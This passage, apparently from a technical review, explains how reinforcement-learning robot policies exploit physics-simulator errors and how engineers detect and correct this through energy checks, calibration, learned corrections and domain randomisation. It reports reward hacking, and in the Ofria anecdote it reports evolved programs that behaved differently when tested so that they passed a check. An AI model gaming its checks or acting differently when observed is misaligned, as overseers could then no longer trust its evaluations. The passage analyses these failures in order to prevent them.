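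difference in return ≤ δR × (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = γδR / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and R = 1, the bound is 9.9. The highest possible return is R / (1 − γ) = 100, so the simulated and real returns differ by less than a tenth of that maximum.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) improved the bound by noticing that tδ eventually exceeds one, which is impossible for a probability. The chance that the two runs have not diverged after t steps is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, and using this lowers the bound from 9.9 to about 9.0. The improvement is larger when the simulator is worse. At δ = 0.01, the original bound is 99 out of 100, which is almost uninformative, while theirs is about 50.

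Lobel and Parr also show, with a two-state example, that no tighter bound is possible. In a robot version of their example, the robot never falls in the simulator and earns a reward of 1 at every step. In reality, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at each step, and it can't get up once it falls. Its return is 100 in the simulator and about 91 in reality.

The lemma covers every policy, including whichever one training selects, so the bound still holds under optimisation. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound, or about 18 points in this example. If a simulator were this accurate everywhere, exploits could do little damage.

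The condition is very demanding, though, partly because total variation doesn't account for how far apart two predictions are. If an engine predicts that a foot will land at one exact point and the real foot always lands half a millimetre away, δ is 1, even if the difference is harmless. Related results use other error measures, some of which do account for distance. The larger difficulty is that the condition must hold everywhere.

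### Why an exploit escapes the bound

Engineers usually check a simulator against recordings of ordinary motion. This measures the average error over ordinary situations, but the lemma requires the largest error over all situations. Exploits happen where δ is large. For example, the contact models in the previous section could be reasonably accurate for a foot that lands gently and still create energy when a foot vibrates rapidly.

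Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model's low average error on recorded data guarantees about a controller optimised in that model. Their bound multiplies the average error by a factor that depends on how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the recordings. They measure this departure by the largest ratio, over all situations, between how often the policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. The reasoning also applies to a physics engine that engineers have checked only on ordinary motion.

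Suppose a simulator is perfect except in one situation, where it is completely wrong (an error of 1), and this situation makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps. The simulator's average error on the recordings is only 0.0001. If a policy spends half its time in that situation, the average error rises to 0.5, which is 5,000 times higher.

Optimisation can lead a policy to the places where the simulator is wrong. Ross and Bagnell point out that a model may make situations that are rare in its data look much better than they are, which steers the learned policy towards them. In their simulated helicopter example, a model fitted to flights near an expert's path is accurate close to that path, but the controller optimised in it flies elsewhere, where the model is inaccurate. They show that the new controller can be arbitrarily worse than the one that collected the data.

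A simulator error can also make a good technique look useless. Training then moves away from that technique, and the engineer may never find out. Training therefore leads the learner to exploit errors that raise the score and avoid those that lower it, even if the simulator contains equal numbers of both.

### Random errors and systematic loopholes

In the gait example, choosing a gait does not change its error. Even the best of a million equally good gaits would appear to be worth only about 1.97, because very large random errors are rare. Reinforcement learning also keeps adjusting the policy, so if an error grows steadily as the behaviour changes, the adjustments can make it larger.

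Write a policy's simulated return as its real return plus the simulator's error:

J_sim(θ) = J_real(θ) + e(θ)

A learner that improves its policy in small steps follows the slope of J_sim, which is the slope of J_real plus the slope of e, and it observes only the sum. Early in training, when the robot can barely stand, much of the improvement is probably real. Once the policy is good, less real return is left to gain, and more of the progress may come from e. At the peak of J_sim, the two slopes cancel. Unless both are zero, the policy has by then given up some real return for a larger error. Muratore and colleagues call such gains in J_sim a "virtual" improvement.

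Further training refines an exploit when the simulator error behind it is systematic. With Karl Sims's twitching swimmers, for example, each slightly faster twitch could score a little higher. If errors were purely random, a gait close to the highest-scoring one might not benefit in the same way, so further training would have no exploit to refine.

Even a perfect optimiser would use a simulator loophole. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm reaching for a light bulb. A barrier blocks the direct path in reality but is missing from the simulator. A policy trained on real demonstrations goes round the barrier, and further training in the simulator replaces the detour with the direct path. Extra training won't bring the detour back, because it is slower in the simulator. The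 paper also proves, with a five-state example, that the best possible policy in a simulator can get stuck in reality.

Yu and colleagues then tested policies on a real robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, across eight tasks. The initial policies, which imitated human demonstrations, succeeded in 37.8% of real trials on average but in only 1.8% of simulated ones, where the team had deliberately made the conditions more varied. Unconstrained reinforcement learning in the simulator raised simulated success to 61.8% but reduced real success to 17.8%.

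In one task, the robot had to push a ball into a small goal. The policy succeeded in 91.1% of simulated attempts and 20% of real ones. It had learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that depended on the simulated contacts. In another task, the robot had to screw in a light bulb, and the policy twisted so forcefully that it pulled the stand off the table. It succeeded in 99.8% of simulated attempts and 37.5% of real ones, down from 50% of real ones before the extra training.

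Each policy had only 8 to 24 real trials per task. On two tasks, the unconstrained method never succeeded even in simulation, so its real failures there are not evidence of exploitation. Across the other tasks, simulated success after training averaged 82%, while real success fell from 40% to 24%. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the two failed tasks, although real success rose slightly on two of the others.

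Yu and colleagues' method, SCORE, outperformed unconstrained training both in simulation, with 76.2% success, and on the real robot, with 89.9%, so a high simulated score was not in itself the problem. SCORE keeps the original imitation policy, which turns random noise into actions, and learns which noise to feed into it. It also adds a small correction to each action. The robot therefore stays close to actions the original policy could already produce and has less opportunity to reach situations where the simulator is badly wrong.

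Because of this restriction, SCORE can't teach the robot something that its original policy never does. It failed to learn to pinch a carrot when it started from a policy for grasping cups, but reached 67% when it started from a policy for grasping bottles that sometimes pinched the bottle's neck.

Yu and colleagues also tested a method that penalises a policy for departing from the demonstrations. On one task, a weak penalty allowed a dangerous strategy that worked in simulation, and a very strong one preserved the original policy's faults. The best setting in between reached 60% on the real robot, compared with 30% for the original policy and 100% for SCORE. The benefit of optimisation thus depends heavily on where the learner is allowed to search. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), which evaluates robot policies in simulation, also notes that even minor differences between simulation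 and reality can make it hard to turn a better simulated score into better performance on a real robot.

### Accurate about the wrong world

A learner that exploits a simulator error has usually learned the simulator's behaviour correctly. Striking the table does trap the ball in the simulator, and the policy has done it many times in training. Many reinforcement learning methods also train a second network to predict the return, and its prediction can be correct too. The exploit is still a problem for the real robot because real physics differs from the simulator's.

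More training is a poor remedy for simulator errors. A learner that misjudges a jump falls over in the simulator, loses reward and adjusts. When the simulator itself is wrong, the learner gets no such correction, because the same faulty physics determines both what happens and how it is scored. More episodes, a larger network or a better algorithm would fit the policy more closely to the simulator, including its faults. Evidence of the fault has to come from outside the score: a physical law that the simulation breaks, a second simulator that gives a different result, or the real robot.

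## Finding an exploit and correcting the simulator

Engineers have to look for exploits because training does not reveal them. If they find one, they can repair the faulty physics, discourage the learner from using the exploit, or measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match.

### Signs of an exploit

The easiest sign to check is a score that is too high or rises too soon. Robert Feldt searched his aircraft-braking simulator for a fault because near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once. When Krcah bred creatures for jumping, some scores improved nearly tenfold, and Lehman and colleagues recount that he found out why only by watching the creatures somersault. His physics was sound but his reward was faulty, so a suspicious score doesn't identify the cause. A score obtained through an exploit can also look reasonable. Yu and colleagues' light-bulb policy scored almost perfectly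 in simulation, but good technique could have produced the same score.

Rapid vibration is a more specific sign of an exploit, because errors in integration and contact tend to grow with fast motion. But it can also be a normal part of early training. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that training usually begins with random joint targets, which make a light robot stutter until the stutter turns into steps. Vibration late in training is therefore stronger evidence of an exploit. If it appears only on the real robot, a mismatch between the simulator and the robot is more likely. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using two simplified motor models. The real robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step, probably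 because the models handled delays badly. Slow exploits, such as the box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena, involve no vibration.

Energy that no motor supplied is stronger evidence, because real physics rules it out. Count the energy of the robot's motion, its height and any compressed springs. Over any stretch of time, the total should obey:

rise in energy ≤ sum of (motor torque × joint speed × time step) + work from outside pushes

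A 100-watt motor can supply only 2 joules during a 0.02-second bounce, so the excess would be obvious if a foot gained most of the 20 joules in the earlier example of a badly simulated floor. The test can miss a smaller gain if friction or drag removes the energy as fast as the error adds it. It also misses a motor that is stronger in simulation than in reality, because the simulated motor's work accounts for the extra energy.

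Engineers can measure penetration directly. Calculating it separately from the engine is safer, since the PhysX bug that Zhou and colleagues traced produced reports of deep overlap between surfaces that were not touching. A separate calculation can also reveal contacts that the engine has dropped. The simulator in *ConCent* could hold only a fixed number of contacts. With full collision modelling and 512 or more copies running at once, it exceeded that limit and discarded some contacts, and training broke down in all three runs.

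In engines with soft contacts, such as MuJoCo, a check for penetration needs a threshold above zero, because a standing robot's feet must sink slightly into the floor before the floor pushes back. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that raising a simulated humanoid by 2 millimetres cut the supporting force by about half. An exploit that stays below the threshold will pass the check.

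Another test is to run the finished policy again with a smaller time step, which takes only a few episodes and no new training. The policy should still issue commands at its original rate, or the test will also change the robot's reaction time. The smaller step would largely remove an exploit of the badly simulated floor, but it would not fix a missing torque limit. It might also make the false ejections in PhysX more violent, because clearing the same overlap in a step a quarter as long takes four times the speed.

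Testing a policy in a second physics engine can expose bugs that a smaller time step doesn't fix. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid to copy human movements in one simulator, IsaacGym, and tested them in two others. On the hardest movements, the average position error was 116 millimetres in IsaacGym, 148 in IsaacSim and 175 in Genesis. There is no sign that these policies were exploiting IsaacGym, so some loss of accuracy is normal and only a collapse is good evidence of an exploit. The engines also need to be independent. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use PhysX, so a policy could exploit the same PhysX bug in both.

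Some exploits would pass all of these tests. An overly strong motor model breaks no conservation law and causes no overlap, and engineers may well copy it into the second engine. Fey and colleagues trained a G1 to copy a jump, and the policy worked on the real robot. They then trained it further to jump higher, and it failed on landing. A policy trained in the same two stages with a more accurate motor model landed safely. The team considers this consistent with the first policy having exploited its motor model, though a higher jump also means a harder landing, which could expose an ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the robot.

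When a policy fails on the robot, how it fails gives some clue to the cause. Aljalbout and colleagues associate overshooting with wrong parameters, unexpected slipping with a crude contact model, and a gradual decline over a long task with accumulated integration errors.

A check can also stop working once it helps decide which behaviours survive. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with small computer programs that copied themselves and evolved. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then varied the inputs, but some programs used their faster method only part of the time and passed by luck. He finally succeeded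 by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing faster programs as they ran. His experiment had no physics engine, but the same could happen with any check that training uses to accept or reject policies, which is a good reason to keep some checks out of training.

### Patching the engine or the scene

Researchers can fix a fault once they find it, as Sims did with his integration method and Cheney's team did with their time step and contact damping. Each fix leaves any undiscovered faults in place.

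Correcting one flaw in a simulator can leave others for a search to exploit. William Punch was working with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy carbon structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, but the search placed every atom at the same point. They asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked why the model had not ruled this out. The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer coincide, and the team ran the search again. It found more structures with very low energy, but these broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

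The second loophole had probably been there from the start. A search that keeps only the best-scoring result doesn't return the second best, so the first loophole could hide the second until the patch removed it. A clean result after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound. How long patching takes depends on how many loopholes still score better than the intended behaviour, which nobody knows in advance. Sims seems to have had few, and the physicists gave up after two.

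Patches can also make a simulator less accurate. Engineers often add friction or damping to keep a simulation stable, and choose the amount without reference to any real object. In *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities trained a robot arm to assemble small parts. At first, the real arm kept stopping short of its targets. The team partly solved this by removing all the arbitrary friction and damping from the simulator. Tan and colleagues suspected that too much damping in Bullet's default motor model was why their simulated Minitaur learned only a slow walk.

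Correcting the scene without changing the engine sometimes helps. *ConCent* fitted the contact surfaces of a block and a box to a real demonstration, which reduced the average error in the block's simulated position from 13.1 to 9.1 millimetres. It then trained policies to push the 40-millimetre block into a 42-millimetre hole and gave each policy 20 attempts on the real robot. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 6 times without the correction and 10 times with it. When the reward also required the same sequence of contacts as the demonstration, the robot succeeded 16 times with the corrected surfaces but only 4 times with the uncorrected ones, presumably because the reward then favoured the wrong contacts. The samples are small, but they suggest that correcting the scene was not enough by itself.

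### Avoiding physics that nobody can repair

Tang and colleagues accepted that their simulator would sometimes let parts overlap. Accurate contact between detailed parts can require thousands of contact points, and the clearance between peg and hole was only about half a millimetre. A learner could therefore score well by pushing the peg through the wall of its socket. Their remedy, the simulation-aware policy update, gives less weight to episodes in which the physics looks unreliable. After each episode, the program:

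1. samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg;
2. works out where each point lies relative to the socket;
3. finds the nearest point on the socket's surface and, if the peg's point is inside the socket's solid material, measures how deep it is;
4. records the greatest depth, d.

If d exceeds 1 millimetre, the program leaves the episode's return out of the policy update. Otherwise, it multiplies the return by a weight:

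weight = 1 − tanh(d / ε)

ε sets how quickly the weight falls as the overlap grows. If ε were 1 millimetre, an overlap of 0.1 millimetres would leave 90% of the return and an overlap of 0.5 millimetres would leave 54%. This discourages even small overlaps. The weighting works only if returns are positive, because shrinking a negative return would reward penetration.

Tang and colleagues compared four versions: ignoring the depth, discarding alone, weighting alone, and both together. They tested each for 5,000 simulated episodes and recounted the successes under stricter rules. The strictest rule accepted an insertion only if the overlap had stayed below 0.5 millimetres. The recount is a useful check because a policy that depends on penetration will lose most of its successes under the strict rules.

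The combined version succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of episodes, depending on the rule. None of the other three exceeded 40% under either the strictest or the most lenient rule. It isn't obvious why discarding and weighting work so much better together than separately.

These results are better evidence that the method helps a robot learn than that it prevents successful exploits. If the unmodified learner had mastered pushing pegs through walls, it should have scored well under the lenient rule, but it did not. The comparison also took place entirely in simulation. On a real arm, the complete system inserted pegs in 46 of 60 attempts and succeeded in 100 of 120 attempts across all part types. But the team didn't run the arm with a policy trained without the depth calculation, so the calculation's contribution to those successes is unknown. The method also requires exact digital models of both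 parts, and it can't detect exploits in which the parts don't overlap.

### Limits on torque and sudden movement

Engineers can also penalise movements that exploits tend to need. An action-rate penalty grows with the difference between consecutive commands, usually with its square. If commands range from −1 to 1, flipping between the extremes adds a penalty of 2² = 4 per step, 400 times the 0.01 added by a change of 0.1. Gao and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.5, and also used penalties of weight 5 for exceeding the limits on torque and joint speed and of weight 1 for slipping feet.

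Training will still favour an exploit if it gains more reward than a penalty of this kind takes away. A hard bound on the commands avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues let the galloping Minitaur swing each leg by at most 0.5 radians either way from its middle position, and chose bounds that also excluded poses in which parts of the robot would collide.

Smoothness penalties also keep the policy within the range where the simulator is accurate. Hwangbo and colleagues' motor model used readings 0.01 seconds apart, so it could miss what the motor did at frequencies above about 100 hertz. They therefore penalised abrupt changes in the policy's output, which partly solved the problem.

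A limit that matches the real motor rules out only what the robot could not have done anyway, but tighter limits can reduce performance. ANYmal learned to roll over and stand up after a fall, and its success rate reached 100% only after Hwangbo and colleagues relaxed the limits on joint speed. Penalties also take time to tune. The team needed about a week to develop the recovery policy, compared with two days for walking, largely because it was hard to express safety concerns such as hard impacts in the reward. Penalties can also prevent learning. Gao and colleagues found that a humanoid trained to copy a jump often learned to stay on the ground, because its early attempts incurred landing penalties. They solved this by initially tolerating deviations of up to 1.5 metres from the intended motion, then gradually reducing the tolerance to 0.3 metres.

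### Measuring the robot and its motors

Calibration is the most direct way to deal with errors that none of the checks would reveal, such as an overly strong motor. The traditional method is system identification, which estimates the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real robot. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart and found each piece's dimensions, mass and centre of mass. They estimated how hard each piece was to rotate from its shape and mass, and measured the motors' friction in experiments.

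They also replaced Bullet's motor model with one based on the physics of an electric motor:

current = (supplied voltage − K × motor speed) / resistance

torque = K × current

K is a constant from the manufacturer's specification. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so a faster motor draws less current and produces less torque. Because the second equation fails at high currents, the team replaced it with a curve that flattens out.

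To measure the delay, the researchers sent the motor a brief pulse and timed how long the sensors took to register movement. The simulator then stored sensor readings and gave them to the policy after the same delay.

After these changes, the real Minitaur no longer fell immediately, and it galloped at 1.18 metres per second, close to the 1.34 it reached in simulation. Tan and colleagues found that controllers failed on the robot if the simulator lacked either the motor model or the delay. When the simulator lacked both, giving the simulated robot random shoves during training did not make up for it.

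ANYmal was harder to model because each of its 12 joints contains a spring between the motor and the leg. Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning equations for these joints, and the resulting policy still fell at the first step. They then trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its recent speeds and the recent gaps between its commanded and actual positions. To collect training data, they moved the real robot's feet up and down at 1 to 25 cycles per second while someone pushed the robot around. Because all 12 joints supplied data at once, the team collected over a million samples in less than four minutes.

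On held-out recordings, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor that delivers any torque instantly. On recordings of the finished walking policies, the errors were 0.97 and 5.74. The network's error was about 30% higher on the policies' own motion, which is the kind of shift that Ross and Bagnell's bound addresses, but it was still far lower than the ideal motor's.

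The rest of the simulator was an ordinary physics engine, and policies trained in the simulator worked on the real ANYmal. One reached 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation, and beat the robot's previous speed record by 25%. The policies kept working for more than three months without modification, even after the team fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

### Corrections learned from recordings

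Hwangbo and colleagues could measure torque at ANYmal's joints, but many robots lack the sensors for this. Engineers can instead record the robot's movements, replay the same commands in the simulator, and learn a correction that makes the simulated movements match the recorded ones. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) distinguishes three things engineers can adjust: fixed parameters such as joint friction, the commands sent to the joints, and the torque itself.

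In *ASAP*, Gao and colleagues corrected the commands. They first trained policies in simulation, ran them on a real G1, and recorded its motion with cameras and onboard sensors. They then trained a second network to adjust each recorded command so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had:

next state = simulator(state, command + correction)

If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. The team then froze the correction and trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator. The real robot runs the new policy without the correction, because its motors already have the weakness that the correction imitates.

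In tests that used IsaacSim as a stand-in for reality, an uncorrected replay was off by an average of 80.8 millimetres after one second. System identification, which adjusted the robot's mass, balance and joint settings, only reduced this to 77.6, while the learned correction reduced it to 37.9. No choice of those parameters could reproduce the difference between the two simulators. *World Translation* (2026) argues more generally that system identification can't capture effects outside its predefined structure.

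Gao and colleagues also tried a network that corrected the simulator's predicted next state directly. It reduced the one-second replay error to 68.1 millimetres, but small errors built up over time. Policies trained with it completed only two thirds of the hardest movements in IsaacSim, while the other methods completed all of them. Correcting the command is probably safer because the physics engine still calculates what happens next. *World Translation* points out a weakness in both approaches, which assume that a robot's recent history contains enough information to work out whatever the sensors can't measure.

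On the real G1, *ASAP* reduced the average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 for a movement that was not in the correction's training data. During data collection, the energetic motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recordings, so the team used 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints.

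Later work has made the recordings easier to collect. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) learned a motor correction without torque sensors for a robot that lifts, throws and drags objects. Their paper, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, presents the correction partly as a way to reduce reward hacking. In *Contact-UAN*, the follow-up for humanoids, Fey and colleagues needed only six and a half minutes of walking and no cameras.

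The main difficulty was setting the robot's starting position for each replay. If the simulated feet are a millimetre or two too high, the floor pushes too weakly, and the network learns to compensate for that instead of for the motors. The team therefore trained another network to estimate, from the robot's own sensors, how far the simulated feet should sink into the floor. In a test between two simulators, policies trained with corrections learned from these starting positions stayed upright for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs, compared with 49.8% when the starting positions came from a cruder estimate.

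The data contained only walking, but the correction also improved other tasks. A real G1 ran with about 20% less torque at similar speeds, and its error in applying a requested force fell by 43%. When the team requested a speed of 3 metres per second, the policy trained without the correction overheated the motors within seconds, while the one trained with it reached 3.13 metres per second. The correction treats each motor separately, so it misses interactions between motors. It also ignores temperature changes, which are too slow to show up in a short recording.

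### Can a simulator be too realistic?

Morgenstein and colleagues, who work on the Apollo humanoid at the company Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, think these efforts can go too far. One of their complaints is that calibration ties a team to one simulator. Engines handle contact and joints differently, so parameters that make one engine match the robot may not work in another. After months of tuning, a team may find it too much work to switch, and it can then pursue only the research its simulator supports.

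Their other complaint is that realistic motors make learning harder for big robots. The controller at each joint applies torque in proportion to the distance from its target position, and the torque per unit of distance is called the gain. To hold up a heavier, taller robot, the gain must rise in proportion to mass times height. If every dimension doubles, mass rises 8-fold and the gain must rise 16-fold, but a motor's maximum torque grows only with its volume, or 8-fold. A random movement that needed half the available torque in the smaller robot therefore needs all of it in the larger one. Early in training, when the learner tries random movements, a large robot's motors are constantly at their limits and the learner discovers little. With lower gains it learns faster, but the policy transfers badly.

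Morgenstein and colleagues propose using two simulators. They first trained Apollo to walk in IsaacLab, with low gains and no joint friction, delays or limits on torque and speed. At the same time, they trained a network to predict the robot's next pose. A second policy then learned to reproduce those poses in a realistic MuJoCo model, and this policy worked on the real robot without further training. The first simulator lacks the limits that stop a learner from using impossible torque, so the method relies on the second to rule out motions the motors can't produce.

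That reliance weakens the objection. Morgenstein and colleagues say that their MuJoCo model needed extensive system identification before policies would transfer, so their method still requires a carefully calibrated simulator after the first stage of training. They report only one case and don't compare it with training in MuJoCo from the start. Tan and colleagues' experience is also evidence against the objection, since the Minitaur learned to gallop only after its simulator became more realistic. The Minitaur is small, though, and the scaling argument applies to large robots.

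The calibration method also affects how closely a team is tied to one simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues' network predicts torque from measurements of real joints, so in principle a team could attach it to any physics engine. The correction in *Contact-UAN* is specific to one simulator because it depends on how far the feet sink into that simulator's floor. But a team that switched engines could keep the six and a half minutes of recordings and train a new correction from them.

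## Domain randomisation: training across many simulators

Calibration gives engineers a single best estimate of the robot, and parts of that estimate will be wrong or go out of date. Floors differ in friction, batteries run down and gears wear. Domain randomisation prepares a policy for such errors without measuring them, by training it across many simulators with randomly varied parameters so that it can't depend on any one set of values. Averaging over many simulators also reduces simulation optimisation bias.

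### The procedure

Engineers who use domain randomisation:

1. choose which parameters to vary, such as masses, friction, delays, motor strength, sensor noise and, for a robot with cameras, the appearance of the scene;
2. choose a range for each parameter, usually around a measured value;
3. draw a new set of values at the start of each episode;
4. train the policy to achieve the highest average return over all the draws.

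In *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), for example, a legged robot learns to explore mazes while its trunk mass, foot size, motor strength and contact softness change between episodes. Its terrain readings arrive up to 60 milliseconds late, its position estimate is off by up to 20 centimetres, and it receives random shoves.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write the objective in a form equivalent to this:

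choose θ to maximise the average, over ξ drawn from p, of J(θ, ξ)

As before, J(θ, ξ) is the return of policy θ in simulator ξ, and p is the distribution the engineers chose. The finished policy usually runs on the real robot with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

An engineer could instead optimise for the worst case:

choose θ to maximise the minimum, over all ξ, of J(θ, ξ)

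A policy trained this way is safer if the real robot resembles one of the harder simulators, but a single impossible simulator can ruin training. If the range includes a floor so slippery that every gait scores zero, every policy has the same worst-case score, so the learner has nothing to improve. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two related methods from 2017. EPOpt maximises the average return over only the fraction of simulators where the policy does worst, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains an opponent that applies destabilising forces to the robot.

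### Two gaits and a glitch

Suppose a simulator has five equally likely friction settings. Gait A scores 10 at one of them because of a glitch in the contact model, but falls over and scores 0 at the other four. Gait B is an ordinary walk that scores 6 at every setting. Training only at the glitchy setting will produce gait A, because it scores higher there. Across all five settings, however, gait A averages 10 / 5 = 2, which is lower than gait B's average of 6.

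If the glitch is present at all five settings, gait A averages 10 and again has the higher average. Worst-case training doesn't help either, because gait A's lowest score is also 10. If the glitch works at only four settings, gait A averages 8 and still beats gait B on average, but worst-case training would now favour gait B.

Domain randomisation removes exploits that depend on the parameters it varies. Its main limit is that it does not remove exploits of errors that all the simulators share. Tao and colleagues' motor model, for example, lacked a torque limit, and varying the friction would not have added one. Yu and colleagues varied the simulated conditions during training, but their robot arm still learned to trap a ball in a way that worked only with the simulated contacts.

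Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe the limit mathematically in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They rewrite the robot's equations of motion so that any change to its mass, friction or motors appears as an extra joint torque that depends on what the robot is doing. Each draw of the parameters produces one pattern of extra torque, and the physics engine's equations determine which patterns are possible. Randomisation can therefore prepare a policy only for a real robot whose difference from the simulator matches one of those patterns. For example, a simplified motor model can't reproduce some kinds of gear friction, whatever values the engineer draws.

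To fix this, they generate the extra torque with a small neural network whose weights they redraw at random in each episode. This covers many more patterns, and they report that it made a full-sized humanoid, TOCABI, more robust than ordinary randomisation did. Random torques might also disrupt an exploit that needs precise timing, but the physics engine would still contain the error behind it.

Engineers can sometimes take an error that all the simulators share and make it vary between them. If a glitch appears only when contacts are very stiff, varying their stiffness makes the glitch unreliable. But engineers have to suspect the contacts first, and Cha and colleagues note that simulators often don't allow changes to contact softness during training.

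### From evolved robots to a robot hand

Domain randomisation predates deep learning. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi, at the University of Sussex, evolved controllers for small robots in simple simulators. He proposed that any feature of the simulator without a reliable counterpart in reality should vary randomly from trial to trial, so that controllers could not evolve to rely on it. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues applied randomisation to vision by training a network on rendered images with random colours, textures and lighting. The network could then locate real objects. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues (2018) applied randomisation to dynamics by training a robot arm to push an object while varying properties such as the masses and damping of the arm's links.

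OpenAI's robot hand was a much harder test. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of the five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand. Training needed millions of samples, too many to collect on the real hand. Whenever the block reached its target orientation, the hand received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes.

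Even after calibration, the team's MuJoCo model only roughly matched the real hand. It turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated contacts as rigid. In training, the team varied the object's size by 5% either way, masses by 50% and surface friction by 30%, and varied joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times its normal value. They also added effects that MuJoCo left out, including play in the motors, delays and small random forces on the object. They didn't give the policy readings from the hand's touch sensors, because their noise would have been hard to simulate.

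With all of these variations, the real hand achieved a median of 13 successes in a row over ten trials, compared with a median of 0 and a best trial of 6 with none of them. Leaving out only the physics variations or only the added effects cut the median to 2. These are large differences, although the team tested one policy per condition and the best policy's trials ranged from 1 success to 50. The same policy had a median of 50 in simulation, so a performance gap remained. The comparison can't separate exploits from ordinary mismatch, because either could make the hand drop the block.

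Randomisation made training much slower. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in a single simulator and about 100 years to do equally well across the randomised ones. On OpenAI's computers, training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half.

### Ranges that widen automatically

The 2018 ranges took months of manual tuning, and they did not stay suitable for long. When OpenAI ran the same policy a year later, after changing the hand and its surroundings, its median fell from 13 to 2. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, therefore automated the choice of ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, works as follows:

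1. Start each range at a single calibrated value.
2. From time to time, set one parameter to the end of its range, draw the others at random, and count the policy's successes.
3. After enough of these tests, widen that end of the range by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, or narrow it if the average is below a lower one.
4. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on draws from the current ranges.

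The simulators thus become more varied only as fast as the policy can handle. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The team also disturbed the simulation with randomly generated neural networks, much as Cha and colleagues did later.

The table shows the average number of successes on the real hand over ten trials. For the cube, a success is a quarter turn of one face or a flip of the whole cube, and a full scramble takes 43 successes. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one, and easier to set up.

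| Training | Block: successes (maximum 50) | Cube: successes (maximum 50) | Cube: full scrambles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, about two weeks | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, longer and at larger scale | 16.0 | 17.8 | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 32.0 | 26.8 | 20% |

An existing program computed which faces to turn, and the policy only carried out the moves. Sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the best policy relied on cameras for these angles instead, it averaged 12.8 successes and never completed the full scramble.

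Real performance rose as the ranges widened, but the policies with the widest ranges also had the most training, so the effect of width can't be isolated from the table. Comparing the two-week policies is fairer, and among those the automatic ranges clearly performed better. Still, the manual ranges suited the 2018 hardware, on which they had produced a median of 13 successes with the block, compared with 11.5 for the two-week automatic policy. The clearest advantage of the automatic method is that engineers don't have to retune the ranges whenever the hardware changes.

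Randomisation mattered even more for vision. Without it, the network that estimated the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is about as bad as guessing at random (an average error of about 127 degrees). With randomisation, the error on real images was about 8 degrees.

### Policies that infer which simulator they are in

The physical parameters usually stay fixed during an episode, so a policy with memory can use its first few movements to learn about them. If the block is heavy, for example, the policy can learn this and push harder. OpenAI's policies used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next. In the 2018 experiments, the policy with memory had a median of 13 successes on the real hand, while two versions without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3.

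Andrychowicz and colleagues also examined what the policy's memory contained. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could predict from it with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although they had not explicitly trained the policy to store this. Akkaya and colleagues got a similar result for the size of the Rubik's cube, but their predictions about its mass were right only 50% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. They suggest that mass matters less for turning the faces.

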